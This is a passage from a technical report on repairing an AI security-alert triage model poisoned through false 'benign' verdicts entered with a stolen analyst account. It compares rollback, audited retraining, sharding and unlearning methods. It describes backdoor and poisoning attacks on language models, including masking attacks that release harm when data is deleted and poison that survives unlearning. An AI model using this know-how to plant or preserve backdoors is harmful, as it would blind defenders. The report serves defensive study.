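Version 1 is the only safe one of the three. Version 2 is only one step back, and just 0.6% of its training data is false, but that amounts to 60 false verdicts, and poisoning attacks have succeeded with numbers in that range.

Going back to version 1 discards what the model learned from 10,000 verdicts, 9,880 of which were honest. This will probably mean extra work for analysts more than missed attacks. An adapter from March may age as Chen and colleagues' written guide did, passing analysts more and more harmless programs it doesn't recognize. If version 1 closes 40% of alerts where version 3 closed 61%, analysts will get about 29 more alerts a day.

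The company could instead keep version 3 and send every alert on "svc-backup" to a person. This keeps everything the model learned from honest verdicts, and would be reasonable for a few days if the analysts can't handle 29 more alerts. But it relies on the replay test having found everything the false verdicts affected. Microsoft treats blocklists as stopgaps in its incident guidance for much the same reason.

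All this assumes that the first false verdict was entered on 10 May. That is the earliest one the company has found, and the attacker may have entered others before it. Login records might show whether that happened, but the company has only 180 days of them, going back to 19 May.

| First false verdict | Newest clean version | Verdicts whose lessons are lost |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | Version 2 | 5,000 |
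| April to June | Version 1 | 10,000 |
| Before April | None, only the untuned base model | 15,000 |

The base model was never trained on the company's verdicts, so it cannot contain the attacker's, but it can still misjudge alerts. Canale's base model closed 84% of attack alerts without tuning and 26.9% after training on correct labels. The two base models that Karlsen and Eilertsen tested apparently made the opposite error, labeling nearly everything malicious before training.

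With a base model like Canale's, version 1 is the better bet even if the company has serious doubts about it. Let $q$ be the chance that version 1 is poisoned, and suppose that a poisoned version closes every attack on the target while a clean one closes 26.9%. Version 1 then closes fewer of the target's attacks than the base model does, on average, as long as

$$q + 0.269\,(1-q) < 0.84, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < 0.78.$$

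On all other accounts, version 1 is better for any value of $q$. If the base model passes everything to analysts, the calculation gives the opposite result, and falling back to that model is like turning off automatic closing. The vendor can find out which kind of base model it has by running the replay test on both the base model and version 1. The test on version 1 may also reveal an older, unsuspected target. Meanwhile, the company can recheck the "benign" verdicts that the stolen account entered before April, starting with those on service accounts.

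After the switch, the vendor should replay the attacks on "svc-backup" again. If the closure rate hasn't changed, version 3 may still be in use, or the product may have a separate memory that nobody has cleaned. Microsoft advises a watch period after each stage of a repair, because one successful test is weak evidence when a system's answers vary.

### How the false verdicts get back in

The false verdicts remain in the training records after a rollback. If the vendor lifts the freeze without further changes, the December training will use 20,000 verdicts, including all 120 false ones, and version 4 will have the same fault as version 3. The freeze has to last until someone has marked the false verdicts and confirmed that the training software skips them. Marking them is better than deleting them because the records are evidence. They also have to be marked in every copy, such as a training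 file that the vendor uploaded to a cloud service in September. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for tracking which user inputs enter which training sets, and a vendor that did so would know where the copies were. Deciding which of the other verdicts to trust is part of retraining.

The model's own closures can also corrupt the next version's training if the vendor saves them as verdicts. Suppose versions 2 and 3 closed 90 real attack alerts on "svc-backup" and the software stored each one as "benign". A search for the stolen analyst account finds the 120 false verdicts entered through it but misses these 90, which carry the model's name. If the company removes only the 120, the next version will train on the other 90, which may be enough to restore the effect. The vendor therefore has to exclude the closures that versions 2 and 3 made, or have people recheck them.

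The third route is through other models. A vendor might train a smaller, cheaper model on version 3's answers, or on explanations that version 3 wrote. When the vendor retires version 3, the second model keeps what it learned. Checking version 3's output for wrong verdicts may not be enough, since Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer Michael in German from lists of numbers alone. Nobody has shown this for triage models, but a vendor should list every model trained on output from version 2 or version 3 and roll those back as well.

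### Reopening closed alerts

None of this reopens an alert that the model has already closed. The attacker may still be inside the network, and the evidence may be in those closed alerts. Versions 2 and 3 were in service for 138 days, from 1 July to 15 November, and at 85 closures a day they closed about 11,700 alerts. Reviewing them all at an hour each would take one person roughly 290 working weeks.

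Version 1 can shorten the list. The vendor runs the closed alerts through it and gives people those that it would not have closed. At the speed Canale measured for a small model, 11 alerts a second, this takes about 18 minutes. Version 1 will miss some attacks too, but through ordinary error, since the false verdicts had no part in its training. If it disagrees with a tenth of the closures on other accounts, and "svc-backup" set off one alert a night, the work looks like this:

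| Alerts to reopen | Number | Weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Those the attacker marked benign | 120 | 3 |
| Those the model closed on "svc-backup" | 138 | 3.5 |
| Other closures that version 1 would not have made | About 1,160 | 29 |
| All remaining closures | About 10,400 | 260 |

The first three rows come to about 12 weeks for three analysts. The 10% is a guess, and an old model could easily disagree with more than that, since it will not recognise programs that arrived after March.

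Grouping related alerts reduces the number of reviews. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, an analyst opens all the alerts on one account or machine within 24 hours as a single dossier, so an intrusion that set off six alerts in a night takes one review. Canale also counts an attack as lost only if none of its alerts reached an analyst. Reviewers could therefore start with the nights on which the model closed every alert, because on other nights a person at least had a chance to notice an attack.

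For the last row, a random sample is a poor substitute for full review. If ten real attacks were hidden among the 10,400 alerts, a sample of 300 would miss all ten about three times out of four. The same 300 hours might be better used to search the whole set for the attacker's known addresses and tools.

Containment would have been much easier if the product had kept the verdicts as memory entries. An administrator could have copied the 120 false entries and deleted them, and the effect would have ended at the next alert. The honest entries would have stayed, and nobody would have had to choose a version to return to or worry about whether an old base model still existed.

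Reviewers would still need to check the closed alerts, and there would be more of them. False notes can take effect without a training run, so the exposure would have begun on 10 May and lasted 189 days, which is about 16,000 closures at the same rate. But if the vendor logs which notes an agent reads before each answer, reviewers could start with the closures in which it had read a false one. The triage model uses its whole adapter for every alert, so its log has no comparable record to search.

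## Retraining from audited verdicts

To recover what the model lost in the rollback, the vendor has to train a new adapter on past verdicts, after people have rechecked them and corrected or removed the doubtful ones.

### Why other remedies are measured against it

If a verdict is not in the training set, it causes no adjustment to the weights, so it cannot influence the new model directly. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, built a definition on this. Training involves chance, so one set of data can produce many slightly different models. Write $T(D)$ for the result of training on data $D$, and $U$ for a procedure meant to make the model forget a part $F$ of that data. The procedure succeeds if

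$$U(T(D),\,F) \;\sim\; T(D \setminus F),$$

where $\sim$ means that both sides produce each possible model with the same probability. Retraining without $F$ meets this condition automatically, because it is the right-hand side. Any quicker method has to show how close it comes.

The new training must not start from the adapter of version 2 or 3. The base model can stay. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) notes that removing the influence of data used only in fine-tuning requires changes only to the adapter.

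A false verdict can still influence the model through anything the vendor computed from it. If the model receives recent analyst decisions as an input, as Sophos's AACT does, one false verdict changes the figures attached to later, honest examples, and the vendor has to recalculate those figures. If a language model wrote explanations to justify the recorded labels, the vendor also has to delete the explanations of the false ones.

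Bourtoule and colleagues were concerned with privacy and explicitly left poisoning aside. They correctly note that their guarantee is stricter than a repair after poisoning needs, since such a repair only has to remove the damage. But the data to remove is harder to identify after poisoning. A person who wants their data deleted can usually say whose data it is, whereas an attacker does not reveal which verdicts are false. The guarantee covers only what is in $F$. If $F$ contains 96 of the 120 false verdicts, retraining produces the kind of model the company would have had if the attacker had entered only the other 24.

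### Computing costs dollars, auditing costs weeks

A rank-16 adapter has only about 0.2% as many parameters as a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *BLADE* (2026). But every training example still has to pass through the whole model, so training time depends mainly on the size of the base model.

Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, trained adapters for BERT, an early language model with about 110 million weights. Ten passes over 48,000 short texts took 1,580 to 1,868 seconds, about half an hour. A model with four billion weights, the size Canale used for triage, needs roughly 36 times as much computation per word. At the same hardware speed, three passes over 20,000 short verdicts would take a little over two hours. Real alerts can include many lines of logs, and if these made each example eight times as long, training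 would take 16 to 19 hours. At about $4 an hour, the price Canale paid for a processor, training would cost roughly $8 to $75.

The analysts' time costs more than the computing. The company has 10,000 verdicts from April to September, and rechecking them all at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or $25,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Rechecking only the 900 entered through the stolen account would take 45 hours and cost $2,250. Even for this smaller audit, labour would still be the main cost if the computing estimate were ten times too low.

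Three minutes is also optimistic. That is enough time for an analyst to read the alert and the comment and look at the backup schedule, but a proper investigation takes about an hour. If one verdict in ten needed a full investigation, the large audit would grow to 1,500 hours and the small one to 135.

A large service cannot recheck every verdict. Turcotte and colleagues worked with 1,202,868 alerts from six months at Sophos. Analysts had placed 161,886 of them in an investigation, and the rest were immediately labeled "benign". Rechecking the benign alerts at three minutes each would take 52,000 hours, or a year's work for about 26 analysts.

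Auditing 10,000 notes in a memory would take about the same labour. If the vendor still has the records, correcting the weights adds only a training run of a day or less.

### What each audit misses

Suppose the attacker had entered only 96 of the 120 false verdicts through the account the company knows about, and the other 24 through a second account that nobody suspects. All of them concern "svc-backup", and whoever rechecks a verdict gets it right.

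| Audit | Verdicts to recheck | Hours | False verdicts left | Honest verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything from the known account | 0 | 0 | 24 | 804 |
| Recheck everything from the known account | 900 | 45 | 24 | 0 |
| Drop everything from 10 May to 20 August | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 5,500 |
| Recheck everything about "svc-backup" | 180 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Recheck a random sample | 300 | 15 | About 116 | 0 |
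| Recheck everything since April | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping all of the account's verdicts is easy, but it also discards the 804 honest ones, which may be hard to replace. If the account belongs to the company's backup specialist, the honest verdicts include the best examples of real backups.

Dropping a whole period works whichever account the attacker used, if the company has the dates right. A false verdict from outside the period, such as one from 9 May, would stay in. Chen and colleagues also set aside old examples, but they do it because a company's standards change. When their written guide goes out of date, they rebuild it from the latest alerts instead of adding to the old examples. By mid-November, dropping the attack period would leave the company with about 11,900 verdicts, more than twice as many as version 1 learned from. The vendor could train on those straight away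 and let the audit continue for a later version.

Rechecking the target's verdicts is the most efficient option in the table. There are only 180 of them, so the company could spend a full hour on each. But this audit depends entirely on knowing the target. It would miss false verdicts about a second account, or about alerts that identify "svc-backup" by a number instead of its name. It would also miss verdicts meant to clear one kind of alert on any account, such as alerts about a particular copying tool. The company should run the replay test first, because it can reveal other accounts to recheck.

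Rechecking all verdicts that came through the known account or concern the known target means reviewing at most 1,080 verdicts, which would take up to 54 hours. This misses only false verdicts that came through an unknown account and concern an unknown target. It seems the sensible audit for a company of this size.

A random sample is good for detecting false verdicts but nearly useless for removing them. With 120 false verdicts among 10,000, a sample of 300 contains at least one of them 97% of the time, but only three or four on average. If another audit has already removed all but 24, a sample of 300 contains none about half the time, and a 95% chance of catching one requires checking about 1,240 verdicts, which takes 62 hours. Finding even one can still be valuable, because it may reveal the second stolen account. Chen and colleagues use sampling in a similar way after deployment. People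 check some of the alerts that the system closed, and a single missed attack triggers a rebuild.

Auditors can sometimes use an alert's records to decide what to check first, instead of choosing at random. Sophos keeps the history of each alert's labels. An auditor with such records could begin with alerts that someone changed from malicious to benign.

Requiring a second analyst to approve verdicts that clear sensitive accounts protects future training sets, but not old ones. If the company's 300 service accounts produce a tenth of its verdicts, the rule requires up to 500 extra checks a quarter, or 25 hours of work. An attacker with two stolen analyst accounts can still approve their own verdicts, and a cover story that deceived one analyst may deceive a second who sees the same evidence. If alerts become "benign" when nobody acts on them, as at Sophos, the rule has to cover those too.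 Otherwise, an attacker with an analyst's account could get an alert labeled benign by ignoring it.

When the two analysts disagree, as honest ones often do, the verdict should stay out of training until someone settles it.

### If 24 false verdicts remain

Reviewers make mistakes, so even an audit that covers all 120 false verdicts might recognise only 80% of them. The remaining 24 would be 0.12% of the 20,000 verdicts in the December training, so the vendor might reasonably think the problem was nearly solved.

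Removing 80% of the poisoned verdicts may not be enough. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the 20,000 honest verdicts don't dilute the 24 that remain. Most of the attacks described earlier needed at least 50 examples, but about 20 were enough at the highest learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried. The effect could vanish or remain almost complete, and we can't tell which from the 80% figure. Goel and colleagues (2024) found that even full retraining can fail when much of the manipulated data hasn't been identified.

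The company can improve its odds by correcting the false verdicts it finds instead of deleting them. Suppose the model cannot tell the attacks on "svc-backup" apart and both labels count equally. If the vendor deletes the 96 and analysts have recorded no true malicious verdicts on such alerts, the remaining 24 all teach "benign", with nothing to oppose them. If the vendor keeps the 96 and relabels them "malicious", the probability of "benign" settles at

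$$\frac{24}{24+96} = 20\%,$$

far below the 70% threshold for closing. Eleven corrected verdicts would be enough to get under 70%.

The attacker's alerts still shape the weights after this retraining, so it isn't exact unlearning. That would be a failure if the goal were privacy, but here the alerts are genuine records of an intrusion and only the labels were wrong. The drawback is that the new model may also send real backups to an analyst, perhaps one alert a night. Reviewers should relabel only the alerts they have properly investigated and leave out any they merely doubt.

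Because training is cheap, the vendor can also use it to test the audit. After each round, it trains a new adapter, replays known attacks on "svc-backup" and compares the closures with version 1's. If the new adapter closes clearly more, false verdicts probably remain in the data. Training two or three adapters with different random orders would show how much of the difference is due to chance. A round costs perhaps $200, as much as four hours of an analyst's time.

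### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to avoid retraining on all the data each time someone asks for a deletion. It divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Within a shard, the software adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. The models vote on every input. To remove one example, the vendor goes back to the copy saved before that example's slice and continues training from there without it, leaving the other models unchanged because they were never trained on it.

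With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining after one deletion could at best be 510 times as fast as full retraining. Measured gains were much smaller because several deletions touch several shards. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 from a set of house-number images, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss, to about four points with ten shards.

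For the invented case, the speed-up disappears. If $K$ deletions fall at random among $S$ shards of a data set of size $N$, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K.$$

With 20,000 verdicts, 20 shards and 120 deletions, sharded retraining is expected to cover 19,838 verdicts, compared with 19,880 for retraining on everything. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit for useful sharding at about three deletions per shard, or 60 here.

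Sharding adapters works, with a similar loss of accuracy. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used five shards and cut retraining from about half an hour to about 145 seconds. They describe this as a hundredfold gain, but by their own times it is 11- to 13-fold. Accuracy fell from 93% to 92% on one task and from 75% to 70% on another. The method did much worse with less training data, so it may also do poorly for a company whose 20 shards would hold 1,000 verdicts each.

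*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) refines this method by training different layers of an adapter on successive slices of the data. The vendor can then make the model forget a slice by switching off that slice's layers and all those trained after it. On Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

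If each quarter were a slice and the slices were trained in date order, the company would have to switch off everything from April on, which is much like returning to version 1. The researchers therefore train several copies with the slices in different orders. A copy trained first on October to December and then on January to March would keep two clean quarters. Switching off layers takes almost no time, so this method could replace an emergency rollback. But the extra copies must be trained in advance, and for a small adapter the same money would pay for a complete retraining afterwards.

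None of this is worth doing just to save computing time when a full run costs $75 or less. Sharding might be more useful as a defence. If the vendor gave each of the company's twelve analysts a shard, false verdicts from one stolen account would reach only one model, and the other eleven could outvote it. Random shards might help too, since 120 false verdicts spread over 20 models would average six per model. These are inferences from the design, and neither Bourtoule and colleagues nor Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested them. A drawback of sharding by analyst is that the other models would also outvote the one specialist who knows what a backup looks like.

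### When deleting data releases the harm

Incomplete deletion can make a model worse. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can arrange this by planting two groups of training examples, one harmful and one that masks the harm. A model trained on both behaves normally. If the attacker then gets someone to delete only the masking group, retraining from scratch produces a model with the harmful behavior.

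The experiments used image classifiers, and the harm was misclassifying one chosen picture. The harmful group and the masking group were each the size of 0.6% of the training data. In the four networks where masking worked best, it hid the harm in 50% to 80% of the runs in which the harmful group was effective. Deleting the masking group changed those networks' general accuracy by about half a point at most, so an ordinary quality check after retraining would not have revealed the problem.

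The researchers also randomly deleted some examples from both groups before training. The harmful group still succeeded in all five runs after losing 30% of its examples, but in only three of five after losing 10%. With so few runs, the exact figures mean little, but they don't support the idea that harm shrinks steadily as bad examples are removed.

A thief with an analyst's password could hardly carry out the main version of this attack, because it requires detailed calculations on a similar model and small changes to the training examples themselves. A simpler version pairs each harmful example with a copy that has the opposite label. An auditor can find these pairs by searching for near-identical alerts with contradictory verdicts. Other researchers have since found defences against the poisoning method that Di and colleagues used, but not against the general idea.

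Partial deletion can go wrong without any such planning. Suppose analysts had recorded 12 true malicious verdicts on attacks like those on "svc-backup", eight of them by the honest owner of the stolen account. If the company rechecks that account's verdicts and deletes only the 96 false ones, 24 false verdicts and 12 true ones remain, and the probability of "benign" is 67%, just under the threshold for closing. If it instead deletes all of the account's verdicts to save 45 hours, it also deletes the eight true ones. That leaves 24 false verdicts and only four true ones, so the probability is 86% and the attacks would still be closed.

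So the vendor has to repeat the replay test after every deletion, even one that removed only false verdicts. It should also control who can order a deletion. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a malicious user could damage a model through deletion requests alone. If one analyst's account is enough to mark verdicts as false, an attacker who steals that account can remove true malicious verdicts from the next training set without entering any false ones.

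## Machine unlearning instead of retraining

A vendor can also use approximate unlearning, which adjusts version 3's weights to try to match the behavior that retraining without the false verdicts would have produced. It usually takes far less computing than training, and some methods need only a few of the false verdicts. The saving matters little to a vendor that can train a new adapter in a day, and results on poisoned data have mostly been poor. But unlearning can sometimes weaken the effect of false verdicts that nobody has found, which retraining can't do.

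### Gradient ascent, step by step

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training run backwards. The software runs the alert from a false verdict through the model and calculates the usual loss, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of "benign". Training would adjust each weight to lower this loss, but gradient ascent adjusts each weight to raise it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L$$

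Here $\theta$ stands for the adapter's weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The software repeats this for all 120 false verdicts, usually several times. Because this can damage everything else the model has learned, vendors would normally train on honest verdicts at the same time and minimise

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{honest}} - L_{\text{false}}.$$

This has no natural stopping point. The loss on honest verdicts can't fall below zero, but the loss on false ones grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the software can always lower the total by making the model more certain that the false verdicts are wrong.

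With two labels, the side effect follows directly from the loss. A triage model gives each alert a score $z_b$ for "benign" and a score $z_m$ for "malicious", and

$$p = \frac{e^{z_b}}{e^{z_b}+e^{z_m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m} = 1-p.$$

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score for "benign" and raises the score for "malicious" by the same amount. These changes get larger as $p$ falls. Suppose the model gives an attack a 95% probability of being benign, and the software can change the two scores directly with $\eta = 1$. After ten steps, the probability is 72%, still above a 70% threshold for closing the alert. After four more steps, it is 4%. An engineer who checked only every ten steps could easily miss the right point to stop.

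In models with more than two classes, pushing inputs away from the wrong label can send them to another wrong class, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. Triage has only two classes, so pushing a real attack away from the wrong class moves it toward the right one. Goel and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where a method that pushes away from the wrong label worked much better on medical scans with two possible labels than on pictures with ten or more classes.

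The nightly backups aren't malicious, but their alerts look very much like the ones the attacker marked benign, so the model might now flag them. In the invented case, that might mean one false alarm a night, or eight or nine a day if the effect spread to all the service accounts. An account that sets off alerts all day could flood the queue. The model would still be reacting to the account's name, but as a sign of malicious activity instead of benign activity. Analysts tired of the false alarms might write a rule to silence the account, which would restore the attacker's blind spot.

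### Eight methods against known poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none worked against every attack, even though they gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and GPT-2, an old language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to distinguish positive from negative ones.

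One attack was meant to lower the classifier's accuracy on all pictures. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, or 2.5% of the data, the results were:

| Method | What it does | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the poisoned model as it is | 69.6% |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to agree with the old model on clean data and disagree on poison | 84.2% |
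| CFk | Continues training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| EUk | Resets the last layers and retrains them | 43.3% |
| NegGrad+ | Combines gradient ascent on poison with training on clean data | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poison | 10% |
| Retraining | Starts again without the poison | 89.2% |

Random guessing with ten classes gives an accuracy of 10%. Continued training recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy, and SCRUB recovered about 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, but the results in their table support a milder conclusion.

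That attack differs from the one in the invented case because it harms the model's answers on everything and clean data directly counteracts it. Their attack on GPT-2 is closer to that case. They poisoned the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". They describe this as flipping the labels, but in the template they print, the answer is "Disney" itself. None of the six methods they tried on this model removed the effect. Resetting and retraining the last layers left GPT-2 with an accuracy of zero.

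Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move a model further than clean ones do, so undoing them takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. In a simple regression model, it took 3,200 clean examples to match the shift from 1,000 poisoned ones. The second is that the shift is almost at right angles to the adjustments clean data produces, so more clean training would hardly reverse it. They tested both explanations only on simple models, but the second fits Souly and colleagues' finding that examples opposing a behavior remove it much faster than ordinary examples do.

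Gradient ascent sometimes works. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that it removed even backdoors designed to resist repair from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. But it was unstable and often went too far, which substantially reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

### Why passing a privacy test means little

Many unlearning methods have good results on privacy tests. The usual test is a membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. If the model's loss on the example is unusually low, the tester guesses that it was. After successful unlearning, the tester should do no better than chance.

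Most of the eight methods did well when Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this test to the image classifier, but the test had barely worked even before unlearning. When set to wrongly flag 1% of examples from outside the training data, it flagged hardly more than 1% of the real training examples, so unlearning had almost nothing to improve.

The researchers then built a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training pictures, recorded it, and later checked whether the model's responses were correlated with it. At the same 1% setting, this test detected 2.8% of the noisy pictures before unlearning. The figure was still 2.8% after continued training on clean data, but fell to 1.5% when random noise was added to each training step. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.8%, but the classifier's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 62%.

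The company needs to know how the model will handle a new attack on "svc-backup" that was not in the training data, and even a perfect privacy test would not show this. Such a test measures whether the model retains a trace of the 120 old alerts. If a vendor offers a privacy result as proof that it has removed the poisoning, the company should also ask for a replay test.

### Removing poison that nobody has found

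Goel and colleagues studied the more realistic case where investigators find only some of the bad data. They put a small white patch in the corner of 500 of 50,000 pictures and labelled all 500 as the same class. Then they gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the 500.

Retraining did not help until the researchers had identified more than about 80% of the poisoned pictures. With 80% identified, the remaining 100 were still enough to teach the new model the same mistake. A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) worked when they had identified only 10%, or 50 pictures.

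SSD doesn't train the model at all. It estimates how much the model's answers depend on each weight, once for the known bad examples ($I_{F,i}$) and once for the training data in general ($I_{S,i}$). If a weight matters much more for the bad examples, SSD shrinks it:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i \times \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{S,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right) \quad\text{if}\quad I_{F,i} > \alpha\, I_{S,i}$$

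The vendor chooses $\alpha$, which controls how many weights shrink, and $\lambda$, which controls how much they shrink. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that matters 800 times as much for the bad examples shrinks to 1/800 of its value, while one that matters five times as much stays the same.

Identifying 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures can be enough for unlearning because all 500 carry the same patch, and the model uses the same few weights to connect that patch with the wrong label. Shrinking those weights breaks the connection for every picture with the patch, including the 450 that nobody identified. With retraining, the model learns the connection again from any poisoned pictures left in the data.

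The method has serious drawbacks. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points with ten classes and 3.3 with a hundred. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining, but the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each result and kept the best. Most combinations worked much less well. SSD also failed completely in another test, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the pictures of cats and dogs. No small group of weights was responsible for that confusion, so SSD had no particular weights to shrink.

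Like the swapped cats and dogs, the false verdicts are genuine records with wrong labels, but they also share an account name, which could act like the white patch. If the model connects "svc-backup" with "benign" through a few adapter weights, SSD might work. But the name also appears in many honest verdicts, so the same weights may help the model recognise real backups. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed on their poisoned classifier even when all the poison had been identified, which they attribute to the more adversarial design of their attacks. Nobody has tried SSD on a language model that sorts alerts.

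### Repairing an adapter with 40 examples

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) provide the best evidence for adapters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 8,000 instructions, 799 of which contained a trigger and had an answer written in the style of science fiction. They then tried to repair the adapter with about 40 of the poisoned examples and 120 clean ones.

The method uses gradient ascent with a different strength for each example. Before starting, the software estimates how strongly each of the 160 examples influences the others. It then applies stronger ascent to poisoned examples that seem typical of the unwanted behavior and weaker ascent to those whose removal would harm performance on the clean ones.

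| Repair | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Training on the 120 clean examples only | 86% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 25.3% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% |
| Retraining without any of the poison | 5.0% |

The comparison with retraining is a little unfair to the other methods, because the retrained model had a complete list of poisoned examples and the others had only 40. A vendor that had found only those 40 could not have reached 5% by retraining, because 759 poisoned examples would still have been in the data. When RapidUn had just ten known examples, the attack still worked 24% of the time.

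Results were worse on a larger set of 57,000 instructions, where RapidUn lowered the attack's success rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 96.7 points for retraining. RapidUn took eight minutes, while retraining took ten hours. If a complete retraining costs the company's vendor $75, the same speed-up would save about $74, which is a small saving when the attack still works most of the time.

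The task may also have been easier to undo than a false verdict would be. Answering an ordinary question with science fiction is unrelated to the rest of the training data, whereas "benign" is the correct answer to most alerts. And the poison made up 10% of the smaller training set, about twelve times its share in version 3.

### Training the model to ignore a name

Once a replay test has identified "svc-backup", the vendor can try to make the model stop reacting to it. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, do this with pairs of texts that are identical except that one contains the trigger. Their method, TICU, trains the model to treat both the same, by minimising

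$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rep}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. $L_{\text{pred}}$ grows when the model gives different probabilities to the two texts in a pair, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ grows when its internal activations differ. $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the weights close to their old values. The researchers set the three constants to 1, 0.1 and 0.05. This method has a sensible end point, unlike gradient ascent, because $L_{\text{pred}}$ and $L_{\text{rep}}$ reach zero when the trigger makes no difference.

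They tested TICU on five language models, three of which had seven billion weights and used adapters. The models sorted film reviews, news articles and social media posts. After the repair, they inserted the trigger into every test text and compared accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean data. When the trigger was a word or phrase, the three larger models' accuracy came within 0.04 to 6.3 percentage points of the clean model's. This is encouraging because an account name is also a word or phrase.

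TICU came closest to the clean model in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, task and attack. One of those 30 was still a failure. When the trigger was a rare sentence structure, the Mistral model sorted only 46.8% of news articles correctly, against 78.5% for the clean model, but the next-best method did slightly worse.

TICU requires that the trigger be known or reconstructed. In these tests, software grouped similar training texts, picked out suspicious groups and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how often it found the right words, and they warn that mistakes at this stage could weaken the repair. The company's job would be easier if the replay test had already identified the trigger name.

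### When the name is real evidence

In those experiments the trigger was irrelevant to the correct answer, but an account name is often relevant. If "svc-backup" copies 40,000 files at two in the morning, it is probably the backup, but if an intern's account does the same, it is probably theft.

Every alert names some account, so the vendor would have to make pairs by swapping one name for another. Suppose the honest data contains equal numbers of real backups on "svc-backup" and thefts on other accounts, and that the alerts differ only in the name. A good model might give the backups a 95% probability of being benign and the thefts 10%. With the published value of $\lambda_1$, and leaving out the two smaller terms, the loss for these answers is 4.45. It drops to 0.64 if the model gives the backups 56% and the thefts 44%. Training would therefore push the model towards uncertainty about both.

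At a threshold of 70%, both kinds of alert would then go to an analyst. The extra work, about one alert a night, would be worthwhile. But if the data contains 90 backups for every ten thefts, the loss is lowest when the model gives both kinds a probability of around 90%. The model would then close thefts on other accounts that it used to catch, creating a much larger blind spot than the one the repair was meant to remove.

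The vendor could avoid this by making pairs only from known attacks. A password-stealing program is an attack whichever account runs it, so the model should give the same answer for every account name. The nightly backups would stay out of the pairs, and the model could still learn from honest verdicts that the backups are harmless. The vendor should also leave out accounts whose names are evidence of an attack, such as a decoy account that no employee uses. Nobody has tested this variant on a triage model.

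A cleaner solution is to include the backup schedule in each alert. The model could then compare the time and server with the planned job, and would rely less on the name as a sign of a legitimate backup. An attacker who copied files during the scheduled hour could still get through, but one who copied them at another time would be less likely to.

### A second target that nobody knows about

Removing one backdoor sometimes weakens others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same models, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors made the model switch language, for example, and two made it write only in capitals or only in lowercase. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, using texts that contained the trigger and continued normally.

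In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did training it to ignore the trigger for capitals or the one for small letters. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no effect. But the two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others.

This might help a company that suspects a second target. If the attacker taught the model to clear both "svc-backup" and an unknown account, training it to ignore "svc-backup" could also make it less likely to clear the unknown account. But the results give reasons to doubt this. A false verdict is one fixed word, so it may behave more like the sentence about Bob than like a change of language. And all eight triggers were groups of three odd words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such groups.

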